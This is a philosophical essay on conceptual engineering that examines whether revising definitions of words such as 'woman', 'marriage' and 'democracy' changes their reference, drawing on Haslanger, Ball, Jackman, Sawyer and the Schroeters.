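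Pines, spruces and firs are all conifers, and they have much more in common than staying green. If they were the only paradigms, the most objective type they share might well be the conifers, and then "evergreen" would exclude hollies and include larches. Getting the right answer requires the gardeners' practice of calling hollies evergreen, or some understanding that the word is used to sort plants by what they do in winter. So the case depends on deference to experts, as Burge's arthritis case does, as well as on similarity to a sample.

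### The argument applied to "woman"

Applied to gender, the reply goes as follows:

1. A word refers to the relevant objective type that its paradigm cases share, even if speakers have false beliefs about that type.
2. Speakers had paradigm cases of women before anyone proposed a revised definition.
3. The relevant type that those cases share is the social position described in the revised definition.
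4. So "woman" already referred to people in that position.
5. So people who accept the revised definition change their beliefs about women and keep the referent of "woman".

To put this in terms of R = M(U, W), we can split U into the parts that matter here. Let P be the paradigm cases, K the sort of type that speakers have specified (if any), and D the description they would give if someone asked them what the word means. Before the revision, U₁ = (P, K, D₁), where D₁ describes women as adult human females. After it, U₂ = (P, K, D₂), where D₂ is the social definition. On objective type externalism, M does not use D. It takes P and K, and W determines which types of that sort the paradigms share. Therefore

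M(U₁, W) = M(U₂, W),

and the revision preserves reference, provided that it leaves P and K as they were. If this is right, a change in the accepted definition of a word need not change its intension, and the change-of-subject objection fails at that premise.

The equation shows only that the referent stays the same, and not, as the third step says, that the referent is the social position. If Haslanger is right about how societies treat them, the people whom speakers would offer as paradigm women do share a social position, but nearly all of them also share female anatomy. If speakers have not specified a sort of type, the word refers by default to the most objective type that the paradigms share, and it is hard to see why this would be the social one. Haslanger wants to count a Chinese woman of the 1790s, a Brazilian woman of the 1890s and an American woman of the 1990s as women, and she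 stresses that they may have lived under very different social relations and kinds of oppression. What they share socially is therefore rather abstract, while they share a great deal anatomically.

The argument is stronger for race. Haslanger defines a racialised group, roughly, as one whose members are privileged or subordinate because of bodily features that people link to ancestry in some region of the world. She takes it as established that no racial genes produce the bundles of physical and cultural traits that people associate with races, and she points out that Brazilians and Americans use different criteria for who is Black. If she is right, no rival biological type is nearly as unified as "female", and the default may well select the social group.

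For gender, then, a defender of the reply probably has to show that K already restricts "woman" to social types. People use the classification to decide, for example, who should stay at home with a sick child. This is some evidence for the restriction, but people can also make such decisions with a word that just means "female".

Haslanger does not claim to have closed this gap. She says that her 2005 paper does nothing to show that her method is the best way to account for gender or race in the United States, and that it aimed to provide a framework in which such accounts deserve to be taken seriously. She also asks whether the constructionist's view, that the social category is what we are really talking about, is ever the *only* reasonable option. She is inclined to think that it sometimes is, but says that she cannot give a full defence in that paper. In her example of "incomplete" grades,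 which teachers award more freely than the rule allows, both sides have a case.

Such a defence would have to explain why a term sometimes doesn't refer to a social category even when no natural one is available. The people convicted of witchcraft at Salem in 1692 shared a social position, because their neighbours feared and accused them. Hardly anyone concludes that "witch" referred to people in that position and that there were witches in Salem. It is much more natural to say the word applied to nobody. Philosophers who think there are no races believe "race" is like "witch" in this respect, and it isn't enough to reply that the people we classify by race have something social in common.

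Bach (2016) worries instead that classifications by objective type are often empirically inadequate and therefore fail politically. He argues that social categories are better understood as natural kinds with historical essences. That would also change Haslanger's reply, because people would then belong to a gender through a shared historical lineage, and resembling the paradigms would no longer be enough.

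### When people ought to track something else

Haslanger recommends different remedies for different gaps between the three concepts. When people profess the right standard but fail to live up to it, they should correct their practice. When their practice tracks something worth tracking but they are wrong about what it is, they should correct their understanding. In other cases, they know what they are tracking but should track something else.

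Haslanger's reply to the change-of-subject objection works when people need only correct their understanding, because the operative concept is then already the target concept. It does not establish continuity of subject when people ought to track something else, a case she returned to in papers published in 2020. Suppose that everyone in a school district counts a pupil as tardy if she arrives after the 8:25 bell. The school board decides that the point of the rule is to stop pupils from missing lessons, and redefines "tardy" to mean arriving after the first lesson has begun. The new rule may be much better, but a girl who arrived at 8:27 last year, before the first lesson began, was tardy then, and the board cannot clear her record by saying that the word never applied to her.

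Haslanger seems to claim more than this in the 2006 paper. Jackman (2020), in *Construction and continuity*, quotes a passage in which she says that disclosing "an operative or a target concept" does not change the subject. She adds that the cases of "parent" point to a social type "either as they stand or adjusted through ameliorative analysis". But adjusting the cases changes P, and the equation holds only if P stays the same. Some adjustments don't affect the referent. Putnam's speaker excludes the glass of gin because it was never a sample of water by his own standards, and "water" still refers to the same thing. If a philosopher instead removes cases because a more just concept would exclude them, earlier speakers were not obviously committed to that reason, and the new list may well point to a different type.

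Jackman also describes a problem that arises when the reply succeeds, which he credits to Cappelen. If the philosopher only reveals an existing meaning, as chemists did with water, the project can look merely descriptive, with no improvement to the concept. A school that realises whom it already means by "parent" can still rewrite its forms so that the grandmother knows where to sign, but this improves people's understanding and use of the concept rather than the concept itself. If the operative concept is a bad one, people have to stop using it, and then they need some other way to show that they are still talking about the same subject.

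The operative and target concepts of woman may therefore not coincide. Haslanger chose her definition in 2000 by asking what feminists need. Finding out what speakers' practice tracks requires looking at how they classify people, what they do when they disagree, and which classifications they take back. Both inquiries might lead to the same category, but a category's usefulness to feminists is not evidence that speakers have been tracking it.

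### Saul's reply

Saul's reply deals mainly with the definitions of race and gender. In her summary, she argues that the problems with these definitions are in some ways less serious than they first appear and in others more serious. She also suggests that ordinary speakers may not have concepts of race and gender at all.

That suggestion could both help and hurt Haslanger. She remarked that people outside a small part of the academic world use "gender" as a polite word for sex. If "woman" in everyday speech simply means "female adult", then ordinary intuitions about women concern something other than a gender and are not evidence against an account of one. But then there is no ordinary concept of gender for the account to reveal, and a philosopher who uses "woman" for a social position has given the word a second meaning.

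Haslanger can answer that people may have a concept without knowing it. If those who think they are sorting others by sex are really sorting them by social position, then their operative concept is one of gender, whatever they would say about it. One way to test this is to look at what people take back. If a ship's crew in 1800 discovered that a sailor they had always believed to be a man was female, they would probably say that she had been a woman all along. But under the 2000 definition, she was not a woman during the disguise if it had lasted for most of her life, because hardly anyone observed or imagined her to have a female body. The crew's correction resembles the one Putnam's speaker makes about the gin, and suggests that they were tracking sex.

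Externalists about "water" rely on corrections like the crew's to show what speakers were talking about. A constructionist might reply that the crew are only expressing their manifest concept, and that their practice lies in how they treated the sailor before the discovery. The constructionist would then need to explain why corrections count for "water" but not for "woman".

Saul also illustrates the gap between manifest and operative concepts with the word "democracy", in an example that Ball quotes in *Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?*. If asked what a democracy is, we will probably say it requires elections without intimidation, a count of all the ballots, and equal access to polling places. Yet we still call countries democracies when we know that officials left ballots uncounted or that someone intimidated voters. So our operative concept may require only regular elections in which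 all adult citizens have a formal right to vote.

The example is awkward for anyone who hopes that operative concepts will always help social critics. If "democracy" refers to whatever practice tracks, then a protester who says her country is not a democracy, because half the polling stations in poor districts have closed, may be wrong. Haslanger can say that the practice should be corrected, since the manifest concept is better here. But that is advice about what to do next, and it leaves open whether the protester's claim was true.

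Ball argues that the demanding account and the lax one are competing analyses of a single concept. Suppose someone judges that democracy requires equal access to polling places, and also that the United States is a democracy. She then learns that some American states have passed voter identification laws designed to make it harder for certain groups to vote. She will feel that her judgements conflict and that it would be irrational to leave them as they are. If "democracy" expressed a different concept in each judgement, they would not conflict, and she could keep both.

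This is a good answer to the worry that Haslanger's distinction splits every contested word in two. It also means that an account of the operative concept isn't automatically right, since it is now one of two candidates. Under objective type externalism, the choice between them depends on what the paradigm democracies have in common, and so on which countries are on the list. If the list contains every country that newspapers call a democracy, the lax account is probably right. The demanding account has a better chance if the list contains only the countries one would mention to explain the word to a child.

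## Ball and Jackman on later agreement fixing earlier meaning

Whether "democracy" sets a demanding standard or a lax one may depend on which countries count as paradigms, and speakers may never have settled that. Henry Jackman (York University, Toronto) and Derek Ball (University of St Andrews) think later events, such as how a debate ends, can settle it, because they help to fix what a word meant earlier. On this view, called temporal externalism, if people come to accept the demanding definition for good reasons, "democracy" had that meaning all along, even for speakers who died before the debate began. The revision therefore doesn't change the word's referent, although nobody could have established this in advance.

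### The islanders and the aeroplane

The standard example comes from a 1982 paper by the philosopher Mark Wilson. As Collins (2011) retells it, some islanders cut off from the modern world use the word "bird" for the birds around them. They see a B-52 bomber land and say that a silver bird has fallen from the sky. After examining it and finding that it is man-made and not alive, they still call it a bird, and they start to call terns and ibises "feathered birds". If the plane had crashed unseen in the jungle and they had found it later, they would have called it a great silver house, and would have kept doing so even after learning that such things can fly.

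Before the plane arrived, "bird" might have applied to all flying things or only to flying animals, and nothing the islanders had said, thought or pointed to favours either interpretation. Collins observes that we can't settle this by Putnam's method of investigating the real nature of the things in question, because we don't yet know which class of things to investigate.

Whichever way they met the plane, the islanders might feel that they were using "bird" just as they always had. Collins turns this into a puzzle. Two claims are attractive. The first is that speakers' behaviour, their brains and the world together determine what a word applies to. The second is that we can trust the islanders, in either history, when they judge that "bird" has kept its meaning. But in this case, facts of these kinds up to the plane's arrival don't settle whether "bird" applies to it. These claims conflict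 if only earlier facts count, but not if later use counts as well.

In *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, Jackman (1999) adapts the story to show why the order of events matters. His islander, Edwin, has the word "ave" and believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. If Edwin first sees planes in the sky, he calls them aves, and when one lands he gives up the belief that all aves are alive. If he first sees planes on the ground, he says they are not aves, and when one takes off he gives up the belief that only aves can fly. Either way, he thinks he has corrected a mistake about aves without changing what he means by the word.

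Wilson held that what a word applies to should be judged by what one can reasonably extrapolate from the community's practice at the time, and he did not conclude that later use fixes earlier meaning. According to Jackman, Wilson preferred something like Hartry Field's theory of partial reference, on which Edwin's word at first refers partly to birds and partly to flying things. "Some aves are tasty" is true because it is true on both readings, while "all aves lay eggs" is neither true nor false. On this view, the meaning of Edwin's word changes when he encounters planes. Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive argument against it, but he thinks anyone who already lets a word's history and the wider community contribute to its meaning has little reason to exclude later use.

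One real case comes from zoology. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a type of zebra in Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking type, in what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They discovered only later that the two interbreed near the Zambezi River and shade gradually into each other. Jackman suggests that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have said that Grant's zebra lives across most of East Africa and looks different further south. Kenyan zebras have striped feet but Zimbabwean ones do not, so on his view the sentence "Grant's zebra has striped feet", uttered in 1820, was true but would have been false if the naturalists had explored the Zambezi first.

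In the notation R = M(U, W), U now covers the whole course of a word's use. Let E be the use before a revision and L the use after it. The referent, both before and after, is

R = M(E + L, W).

If the debate had ended differently, with later use L′, the referent would have been M(E + L′, W). That might have been a different referent, but it would still have been the same before and after the debate. A revision can't change the referent by changing U, because U already includes the revision.

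Without some limit on L, speakers could never change the subject. For Jackman, later use counts only if it develops what was already there. Edwin's beliefs about aves conflict once he knows about planes, and he can restore consistency in more than one way. Jackman calls a consistent outcome "accessible" if it preserves enough of the firmly held beliefs and applications, and no rival outcome preserves significantly more. If speakers settle on an accessible outcome, the word meant that all along; otherwise its meaning has changed, as it did with "girl", which once applied to boys too. Calling a dog's tail a leg is presumably not an accessible outcome, so temporal externalists can agree that dogs have always had four legs.

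### The argument about the purpose of marriage

Ball (2020), in *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change (Or, Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?)*, starts from the way people argue. His target is the view that a revised definition gives a word a new meaning, so that someone who says two men can marry each other is only proposing to use "marry" differently. (Ball takes the dispute to be about whether a law allowing such marriages would make sense, and not about what the law currently allows.)

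Suppose an opponent of same-sex marriage says that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. If the two sides mean different things by "marriage", we have to distinguish marriage₁, which by definition only a man and a woman can enter, from marriage₂, which is open to same-sex couples. Ball thinks a good interpretation should give the opponent reasonable grounds for her remark and make it relevant to the debate.

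- If she is talking about marriage₁, her remark may well be true, but it is irrelevant. A supporter of same-sex marriage can accept it and still hold that the word should stand for marriage₂.
- If she is talking about marriage₂, her remark is plainly false. Nor is she showing that the supporter's view has an absurd consequence, since nothing in that view implies that marriage₂ exists to produce children.

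Yet supporters usually treat the remark as a threat and argue against it. They point out, for example, that couples too old to have children can marry. Someone who has merely decided to call tails "legs" doesn't need to argue. If you tell him horses have only four legs, he can agree that they do in your sense of the word. Ball concludes that the two sides mean the same thing by "marriage", and he calls this reasoning the "argument argument".

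One reply is that the parties are negotiating how to use a word. If a shivering newcomer to an Antarctic research station asks "Is this cold?", and a colleague points at the thermometer and says "This isn't cold", the newcomer learns how people there use "cold". Ball agrees that disputes about marriage are partly like this, but he finds it hard to see how the remark about children could support a proposal about a word. That seems too quick, because the word "marriage" brings legal rights and social standing, and an opponent might think these should go to the status whose purpose is to produce children. Her remark would then be a reason to reserve the word for marriage₁. The point about elderly couples would be a good answer, because it shows that people already give the word, and the standing, to couples who will have no children.

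Another reply is that both sides are confused. Ball grants that this is possible, but notes that nearly everyone reacts the same way, including philosophers trained to distinguish a word from what it stands for. He would accept such widespread confusion only if there were no better interpretation.

Ball also appeals to how people describe a change of mind. Someone persuaded by the arguments will say that she once mistakenly believed marriage between two women to be impossible. If "marriage" changed its meaning when she changed her mind, she is misdescribing herself, since her old belief was about marriage₁ and was true. But she remembers her old view well and has thought carefully about the new one. The negotiation reply explains this case less well, because she is reporting a mistake about marriage and not just a new policy for using the word.

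These arguments give some support to the claim that both sides share a meaning, but they don't show that later agreement helped fix it. Haslanger could say that both sides inherited the word along with the same paradigm marriages. Ball still has to explain how a definition that people accept only at the end of a debate could apply to what they said at the beginning.

### A definition that comes late

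He begins with implicit definition, in which we give a word its meaning by stipulating that some sentence containing it is true. Suppose we introduce "metre" by stipulating that a certain rod is one metre long. Our stipulation doesn't change the rod's length. It only makes "metre" the name of that length, since no other meaning would make the sentence true.

A definition can also fix a word's meaning for people who have never heard the definition. Ball imagines parents who stipulate that the baby in a certain hospital room, at a certain time, is Ansel. Years later, people who know nothing about the room can use the name to talk about him. Kripke's account of names leads us to expect this, and Ball thinks the point holds for more than names. The philosopher Timothy Williamson describes an expert who rejects even "every vixen is a vixen", because he thinks "every" implies that there are some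 vixens and he believes there are none. The expert is wrong, but he still seems to understand "every". So someone can understand a word without accepting the sentences that define it.

Ball uses this to give his own account of analytic truth. Philosophers have traditionally called a sentence analytic if it is true in virtue of its meaning. Ball reverses this and speaks of "meaning in virtue of truth". In his sense, a sentence is analytic with respect to a word if stipulating that the sentence is true partly fixes what the word means. If we require "all bachelors are unmarried" to be true, we rule out every interpretation on which "bachelor" applies to a married man. This narrows down the meaning of "bachelor" without settling it completely. Competent speakers may not know that such a sentence is true, and they may even reject it.

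If a stranger's stipulation in the distant past can help fix what I mean without my knowing about it, Ball sees no reason why the stipulation has to come first. People can use a word for centuries and only then adopt the definition that fixes its meaning for the whole period. Accepting a revised analysis at the end of a debate can be a stipulation of this sort, even though people accept it in response to arguments. Haslanger's definition of "woman" could therefore turn out to be analytic of the word as people have always used it. Ball says this depends on whether its defenders make a case that convinces us.

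A chain of speakers leads from Ansel's naming to my use of his name, but nothing leads from a definition adopted in 2015 back to what somebody said in 1950. Jackman answers that later use can be relevant to earlier use without causing it. We can describe an event by its effects, as when we call John's jump fatal, and later use helps determine which practice the earlier speaker was taking part in. This shows that there is nothing mysterious about describing the past in the light of what came next. But whether John's jump was fatal depends on what happened afterwards, while whether he was frightened when he jumped doesn't, and the example doesn't show that meaning something by a word is like the first case rather than the second.

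### How the debate ends

Ball contrasts two accounts of how the meaning of "marriage" is fixed. On the one he calls Beginning of Debate, everything that fixes the meaning is in place when the discussion starts. So if people accept at the start that marriage is the union of one man and one woman, nobody can successfully argue for same-sex marriage without changing the subject. On the End of Debate account, the discussion itself can help fix the meaning. Ball finds the first account perverse because it implies that if everyone moves, for apparently good reasons, from rejecting same-sex marriage to accepting it, they are all making a mistake. Other things being equal, he says, we should prefer the views people hold after they have considered the evidence.

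This leaves out a position that Haslanger's reply makes available. The facts that fix a word's meaning might all be in place from the start and include paradigm cases and the world, as well as the definition people accept. People in 1950 could then have been wrong about marriage, and argument could reveal the mistake, without later facts helping to fix the word's meaning. Cases like Edwin's, where the earlier facts leave more than one answer open, give a better reason to think that the end of a debate helps fix what a word meant earlier. Ball's argument is therefore strongest if "marriage" in 1950 was like "ave" before the planes came.

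Once the debate has ended, the remark about children can turn out in different ways:

1. The opponent convinces the supporter. Her remark was then a good argument, and it may even become part of what defines "marriage".
2. The supporter convinces the opponent. Her remark was relevant, and perhaps reasonable at the time, but it was false.
3. They agree that they were talking past each other. The word then had two meanings in their conversation, and the remark was either true and irrelevant or obviously false. The supporter should have set it aside instead of arguing against it.

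Ball accepts that people sometimes change the subject. If everyone concludes that they have, that can make it so. On his view, Jackson's philosopher, who announces what he will mean by "free action", changes the subject if people treat the announcement that way, for instance by refusing to argue about whether he is right. But this also makes the argument argument provisional. The parties' arguing back is evidence that they share a meaning, and they can undo that evidence by deciding afterwards that the dispute was verbal.

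### Propaganda and accident

Ball requires people to accept the definition on reasonable grounds, and he allows that discussions can go wrong. If acceptance alone fixed meaning, a government could apparently make its definition true of the past by broadcasting it until nobody objected, and a definition might also win because its opponents got tired of arguing.

Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, says that a change in usage shows what a word meant before only if people made the change for reasons that bear on what is true. For example, people stopped calling whales fish because they learned that whales are more like mammals in many important respects. "Zipper" was once a brand name, and became the word for any such fastener because the brand was so successful. That success explains the change but doesn't justify it, so the change doesn't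 show what "zipper" meant before.

Jackman uses this distinction to answer Jessica Brown, who objects that speakers don't defer to future usage. She imagines linguists in 1820 who had a good theory of language change and predicted that people would one day apply "Grant's zebra" more widely. Zoologists would have taken this as a forecast of a new meaning, not as evidence that they were wrong about striped feet. Jackman agrees, but says that such a theory would be about changes like the one in "zipper". If he learned that in three years scientists would no longer classify a certain substance as a protein, he would probably conclude that it isn't one now. Jussi Haukioja bases his defence of the view on such dispositions in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019). If speakers are already disposed to revise their judgements in light of later use, then later use gets its authority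 from their own present attitudes.

The distinction excludes propaganda that produces a change where there was no reason for one. But when the use of a word really is inconsistent, people have good reason to change it somehow, and propaganda can determine how. Edwin had a reason to call planes aves, but it was an accident that he had it before he had the opposite one. Jackman accepts this, and says that a change can be an improvement even if a different change would also have been one. If an accident can determine which of two accessible meanings a word gets, it is hard to see why a clever campaign could not. This hardly matters for zebras' feet, but with "marriage" or "woman" it invites the charge that using later agreement to settle earlier meaning favours whoever wins.

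"Planet" is a difficult case too. The astronomers who voted in 2006 had good reason to change something, since the discovery of Eris had shown that the old use was unsettled. By Jackman's test, it seems their decision should apply to earlier speakers, but few people would say that schoolbooks in 1990 were wrong to list nine planets. Jackman could reply that Pluto was so firmly classed as a planet that a meaning excluding it was not accessible. But whales were also firmly classed as fish, and he doesn't say how to measure how much of the old use an outcome must preserve.

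In the draft paper *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use*, Jackman argues that a community can be wrong even after it has reached agreement. On his account, a word has the meaning that makes the largest share of speakers' commitments as a whole true, so any single part of their use can be mistaken, however long it lasts. Suppose chemists define gold by a reliable test, but nobody ever applies the test to a certain platinum ring. People could call the ring gold forever and always be wrong.

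### Debates that never end

Many philosophical disputes end neither in agreement nor in the conclusion that the dispute was verbal. Ball admits that he can draw no definite prediction about such cases from his argument. The meaning of the disputed word will then depend on past, present and future use, and probably also on the social and physical surroundings, but he offers no formula for weighing these factors.

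Jackman distinguishes words whose meaning is not yet settled from words that never acquire a definite meaning. If Edwin's people had died out before any plane appeared, "ave" would have stayed indeterminate between birds and flying things. A word also stays indeterminate if a community splits and each half settles on a different accessible meaning, because neither half can claim to settle what their common ancestors meant. Jackman thinks these results match what we would say anyway. But such a split is a real possibility for "marriage", since some countries recognise same-sex marriages and others don't. If the disagreement lasts and both meanings were accessible in 1950, people in 1950 may have meant nothing definite on the disputed point.

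This makes the reply less useful to someone proposing a definition now. While the debate continues, she can't use her eventual success as evidence that the definition describes what the word has always meant. She can say only that if people accept the definition for good reasons, it will have been correct all along.

### Earlier beliefs and later events

In 1950, someone says that two women could never marry each other, whatever the law said. If the later debate fixes the meaning of "marry" so that they could, the speaker's belief was false, though no evidence available in 1950 would have shown this. Later events may seem to have retroactively changed the belief from true to false.

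Jackman denies that anything has changed. He gives the analogy of a man who buys a lottery ticket whose number comes up five days later. The man bought the winning ticket, even though the draw had not yet taken place, and the draw did not change the ticket. Likewise, later use of a word does not change zebras' feet or anyone's marriage. It helps determine which claim the earlier speaker made, and the facts determine whether that claim is true.

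Jackman states this precisely with a framework from the logic of time in which the future branches into possible histories. A word has its meaning at a moment *relative to a history*, and its reference is settled at that moment if it is the same in every history that passes through the moment. In 1820, some histories led to the narrow use of "Grant's zebra" and others to the wide one, so the name's reference was not settled. By 1840 only histories with the narrow use remained, so it was then settled that the name had referred to the Kenyan zebras in 1820. "Not settled" means that some of what we need in order to interpret the name had not happened yet, not that the name had a special referent that it later lost.

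The framework also answers a puzzle about Edwin. If what he does in 1998 makes it the case that he always meant birds by "ave", then he already meant birds in 1987, and there seems to be nothing left for him to bring about in 1998. Jackman replies that in 1998 Edwin *settles* what he meant, which he can do even if he already meant it in 1987.

This makes the view consistent, but the woman in 1950 still can't find out exactly what she is saying. Jackman points out that Burge's patient doesn't fully know what "arthritis" means either, and that externalists have come to accept this. Unlike her, though, the patient can look the word up. Jackman thinks this makes no difference to self-knowledge, which concerns what speakers can know by introspection, not what they can look up. That is a fair answer about self-knowledge, but it is less satisfying for anyone who thinks a speaker's community should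 be able, at least in principle, to work out what she meant while she is still alive.

### What is left for conceptual engineers

Ball and Jackman draw different lessons for conceptual engineering. Jackman recommends temporal externalism to conceptual engineers because it lets them be creative without changing the subject. He argues that many disputed concepts contain conflicts. For example, we may believe that knowledge requires certainty but still credit people with knowledge when they are not certain. We can resolve such a conflict in several ways, and practical considerations can help us choose. Cappelen objects that temporal externalism gives us even less control over what we mean, since people may refine our words after we are dead. Jackman answers that incomplete control is different from no control.

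Ball concludes that there is no separate task of conceptual engineering. On his view, we accept or reject competing claims, such as that marriage requires a man and a woman, on good or bad grounds, and seldom have to choose between two concepts. Our choices help determine what our words mean, but Ball thinks that is just part of having beliefs. The only remaining questions are about which claims to accept, and philosophers of science and epistemologists have long worked on those.

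That conclusion is hard to combine with the cases that best support his view. If the earlier facts already favour one definition, we can look for evidence about which definition is true, as Ball says, but we don't need later agreement to fix the meaning. If the earlier facts leave two definitions open, evidence about marriage so far can't show which is true, because that depends partly on which one we accept. People then need some other reason to choose, such as what the institution is for or whom each definition would harm. Haslanger's ameliorative projects are designed to answer those questions.

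## Sawyer, the Schroeters and Mamin on what connects old and new use

Temporal externalists hold that the outcome of a debate helps determine what the debaters were talking about. In *Truth and Objectivity in Conceptual Engineering*, Sarah Sawyer objects to Ball's version of this view that people can consider all the evidence, come to agree, and still be wrong. Jackman's version allows for some mistakes of this kind, such as everyone calling a platinum ring gold. Sawyer agrees with Ball that we should prefer the views people hold after inquiry, but her reason is that those views are more likely to be true of the thing under discussion, which doesn't mean that they help determine what that thing is. If she is right, something other than agreement has to connect the old use of a word with the new. Sawyer, Laura and François Schroeter, and Cyrill Mamin each propose a different connection.

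### Sawyer on meanings and concepts

Sawyer distinguishes a term's linguistic meaning from the concept it expresses, though philosophers often treat "meaning" and "concept" as interchangeable. A term gets its meaning from how a community uses it and whom its members defer to. The meaning sets the conditions a thing must satisfy for the term to apply, and so determines the term's extension. The concept is a component of thought that connects the term to a topic. In the cases that concern Sawyer, thinkers have the concept they do because they are causally related to examples of an objective property, whatever they believe about those examples.

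She also distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the set of beliefs that someone associates with the concept. Burge's patient and his doctor share the concept of arthritis but have different conceptions of it, which is why they really disagree about whether he can have it in his thigh. A whole community can have a mistaken conception too. Kripke imagined discovering that people had only ever observed tigers in poor conditions, and that tigers are really shy, three-legged herbivores. We would have to rewrite the dictionary entry for "tiger", but the new entry would still be about tigers.

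The definition of "atom" once required atoms to be indivisible and now requires them to have parts. Sawyer points out in *The role of concepts in fixing language* that the old and new extensions therefore have no members in common, since nothing can be both divisible and indivisible. She holds that the word's meaning changed but the concept stayed the same and continued to represent atoms. "Meat", by contrast, once meant food in general and now means animal flesh, and nobody thinks that people who called apples meat had a mistaken theory of meat. *The Importance of Concepts* (Sawyer 2018) describes these as two kinds of meaning shift. The subject matter changed along with the meaning of "meat", but a concept kept it stable when the meaning of "atom" changed.

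This account needs two rules where the notation R = M(U, W) has only one. Let D be the definition that a community accepts, C its members' causal contact with examples, and A the set of things that the term applies to. Then

A = N(D, W) and R = M(C, W),

where N is the rule for linguistic meaning and M is the rule for reference. A revision replaces D₁ with D₂, which can change A, but it leaves C alone and so preserves R. Sawyer therefore accepts something that other defenders of a constant referent usually deny, namely that revising a word's definition changes its intension. She denies that a change of intension changes the subject.

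It seems to follow that a chemist who said in 1850 that water contains atoms of oxygen expressed a true thought with a sentence that was false because water contains nothing indivisible of that sort. This result is odd, but it gives Sawyer an answer to Sundell's point that the two schoolbooks can both be true if "planet" changed its meaning. Two sentences can be compatible while the thoughts they express contradict each other.

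On this view, Carnap and Putnam could each be partly right about "fish". If people in 1700 defined a fish as an animal that lives in water, then the sentence "whales are fish" was true in their language. But the thought a sailor expressed with it was false if his concept came from contact with cod, herring and the like. This condition, however, faces the same difficulty as pointing at a cod, since causal contact with a cod is also contact with something that lives in water.

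Sawyer would deny continuity for "meat", and also for "phlogiston", the substance that burning things were supposed to give off. No such substance existed for the concept to represent, so chemists discarded the term instead of revising it. She allows continuity beyond natural kinds, requiring only that a whole community could be wrong about the thing. Nobody stipulated what social class is, for example, and social scientists have had to discover how it affects people's health and life expectancy.

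### Sawyer's case against Cappelen

Cappelen tries to do without concepts. He argues from how we report speech that a topic can stay the same when an intension changes. For example, if two people call a theory interesting by slightly different standards, we are willing to report that they said the same thing.

Sawyer accepts this, but argues that it explains only variation at the edges. Different standards for "interesting" usually pick out sets that largely overlap. Where there is no overlap, we treat the topics as different, so a discussion of which five-year-olds are tall has a different topic from a discussion of which professional basketball players are. But philosophical revisions can change more than the edges of an extension. Suppose that a word for a race once applied only to members of a biological race, and that there are no biological races. The word then applied to nobody, but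 after a revision that defines race socially, it applies to millions of people. Similarity between the extensions can't explain why the old and new uses share a topic. Sawyer concludes that a word needs a second connection to its topic, independent of its extension, and that concepts supply it.

Haslanger could resist this argument. On objective type externalism, the accepted definition never fixed the extension of "atom", so the word applied to the same things before and after physicists split the atom. Concepts then have no complete change of extension to explain. Sawyer's examples work against Cappelen only if definitions determine extension as she says they do.

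Her other objection doesn't depend on this. Cappelen says that successfully revising a word such as "person" changes what a person *is*. Sawyer replies that this removes the stable topic he was trying to preserve. If the nature of belief changes whenever we redefine "belief", there is no one thing for the earlier and later speakers to disagree about. Cappelen applies the claim to natural kinds too, so rewriting the dictionary entry in Kripke's story would change the nature of tigers.

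Cappelen admits that the sentence "what a belief is has changed" is, strictly speaking, false whenever anyone utters it, because at any given time "belief" has one stable intension. He says the speaker also conveys some further true claim. Sawyer can't see what that claim would be unless it is about the word "belief", and Cappelen wanted to describe revision without mentioning words. She adds that his view conflates persuading people to adopt a new definition with being right about it, when an advocate can do either without the other.

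### The Schroeters on a connected practice

Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh (2020), in *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, ask how two lawyers can both be talking about defamation when they disagree about what it is. In their example, a businessman sues a newspaper for defamation after it reports that he has been helping the police investigate a mafia boss. The newspaper's lawyer says that a report is defamatory only if it lowers someone's reputation among right-thinking people, who approve of helping the police. The businessman's lawyer answers that in the client's social circle, a reputation as an informer is the worst a man can have and may get him killed. The lawyers might also disagree about the purpose of defamation law, or even about what law is, so it is hard to find a more basic definition that they share.

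The traditional answer is that two people share a topic if their understandings of it match. Schroeter and colleagues compare this to the theory that someone is the same person over time because her earlier and later stages share a property, such as a soul. On another theory, the stages belong to one person because they are causally connected in the right way. Schroeter and colleagues propose a similar account of topics, on which two people share a topic if what they say is connected in the right way. If two people are arguing about the composer Ruth Crawford Seeger and a third breaks in to ask who she is, he is already talking about her, even though he knows nothing about her, because his question is connected to what the others said.

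*Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, by Laura and François Schroeter, explains what the connection consists of. When you have several thoughts about Emmanuel Macron, they immediately seem to be about the same man. You don't infer this, and no evidence could make it more certain. But if you suspect that a boy called Emmanuel whom you knew as a child grew up to be the president, you can still make sense of doubting it even after you become convinced. The Schroeters think the mind produces the automatic appearance of sameness by storing information in something like files. Memory connects a person's file to its earlier stages, and conversation connects it to other people's files. These chains form a shared practice that can last for centuries.

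The chains show which uses to interpret together, but they don't determine what the practice refers to. To work that out, the Schroeters ask which interests have sustained and justified the practice, and then which possible referent best serves those interests. In the case of "free will", perhaps we call actions free mainly because we want to know whether their cause lay in the agent or outside her. Or perhaps we mainly want to know whom to praise and blame, in which case free actions might require an ability to reflect and the absence of certain psychological pressures. Choosing between these accounts depends partly on which interest we judge to matter most, and partly on history and facts about the actions.

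M takes as input the whole chain of connected uses and the interests behind it, and W determines what serves those interests best. A revision within the practice normally preserves the referent because M applies to the practice as a whole. This resembles Jackman's view, and if later speakers belong to the chain, their interests presumably count too. It differs from Jackman's view in that the correct interpretation is the one that ideally careful and well-informed participants would reach, so the actual participants could end their debate by agreeing on the wrong one.

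For "fish", the answer depends on why people grouped these animals together. If they wanted to learn from one fish what to expect of the next, such as how it breathes and breeds, the group of gill-breathing vertebrates suits that purpose much better than a group that includes whales. If they mainly wanted a word for animals they could hunt at sea or eat on a fast day, Carnap's broader group may be more useful.

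The Schroeters think continuity requires a chain connecting two uses, but that a chain is not always enough. An unbroken chain connects medieval and present uses of "Madagascar", but the earlier speakers were collecting information about the mainland and the later ones about the island, so no single interpretation fits both groups. The Schroeters therefore divide the practice into two parts, each with its own referent.

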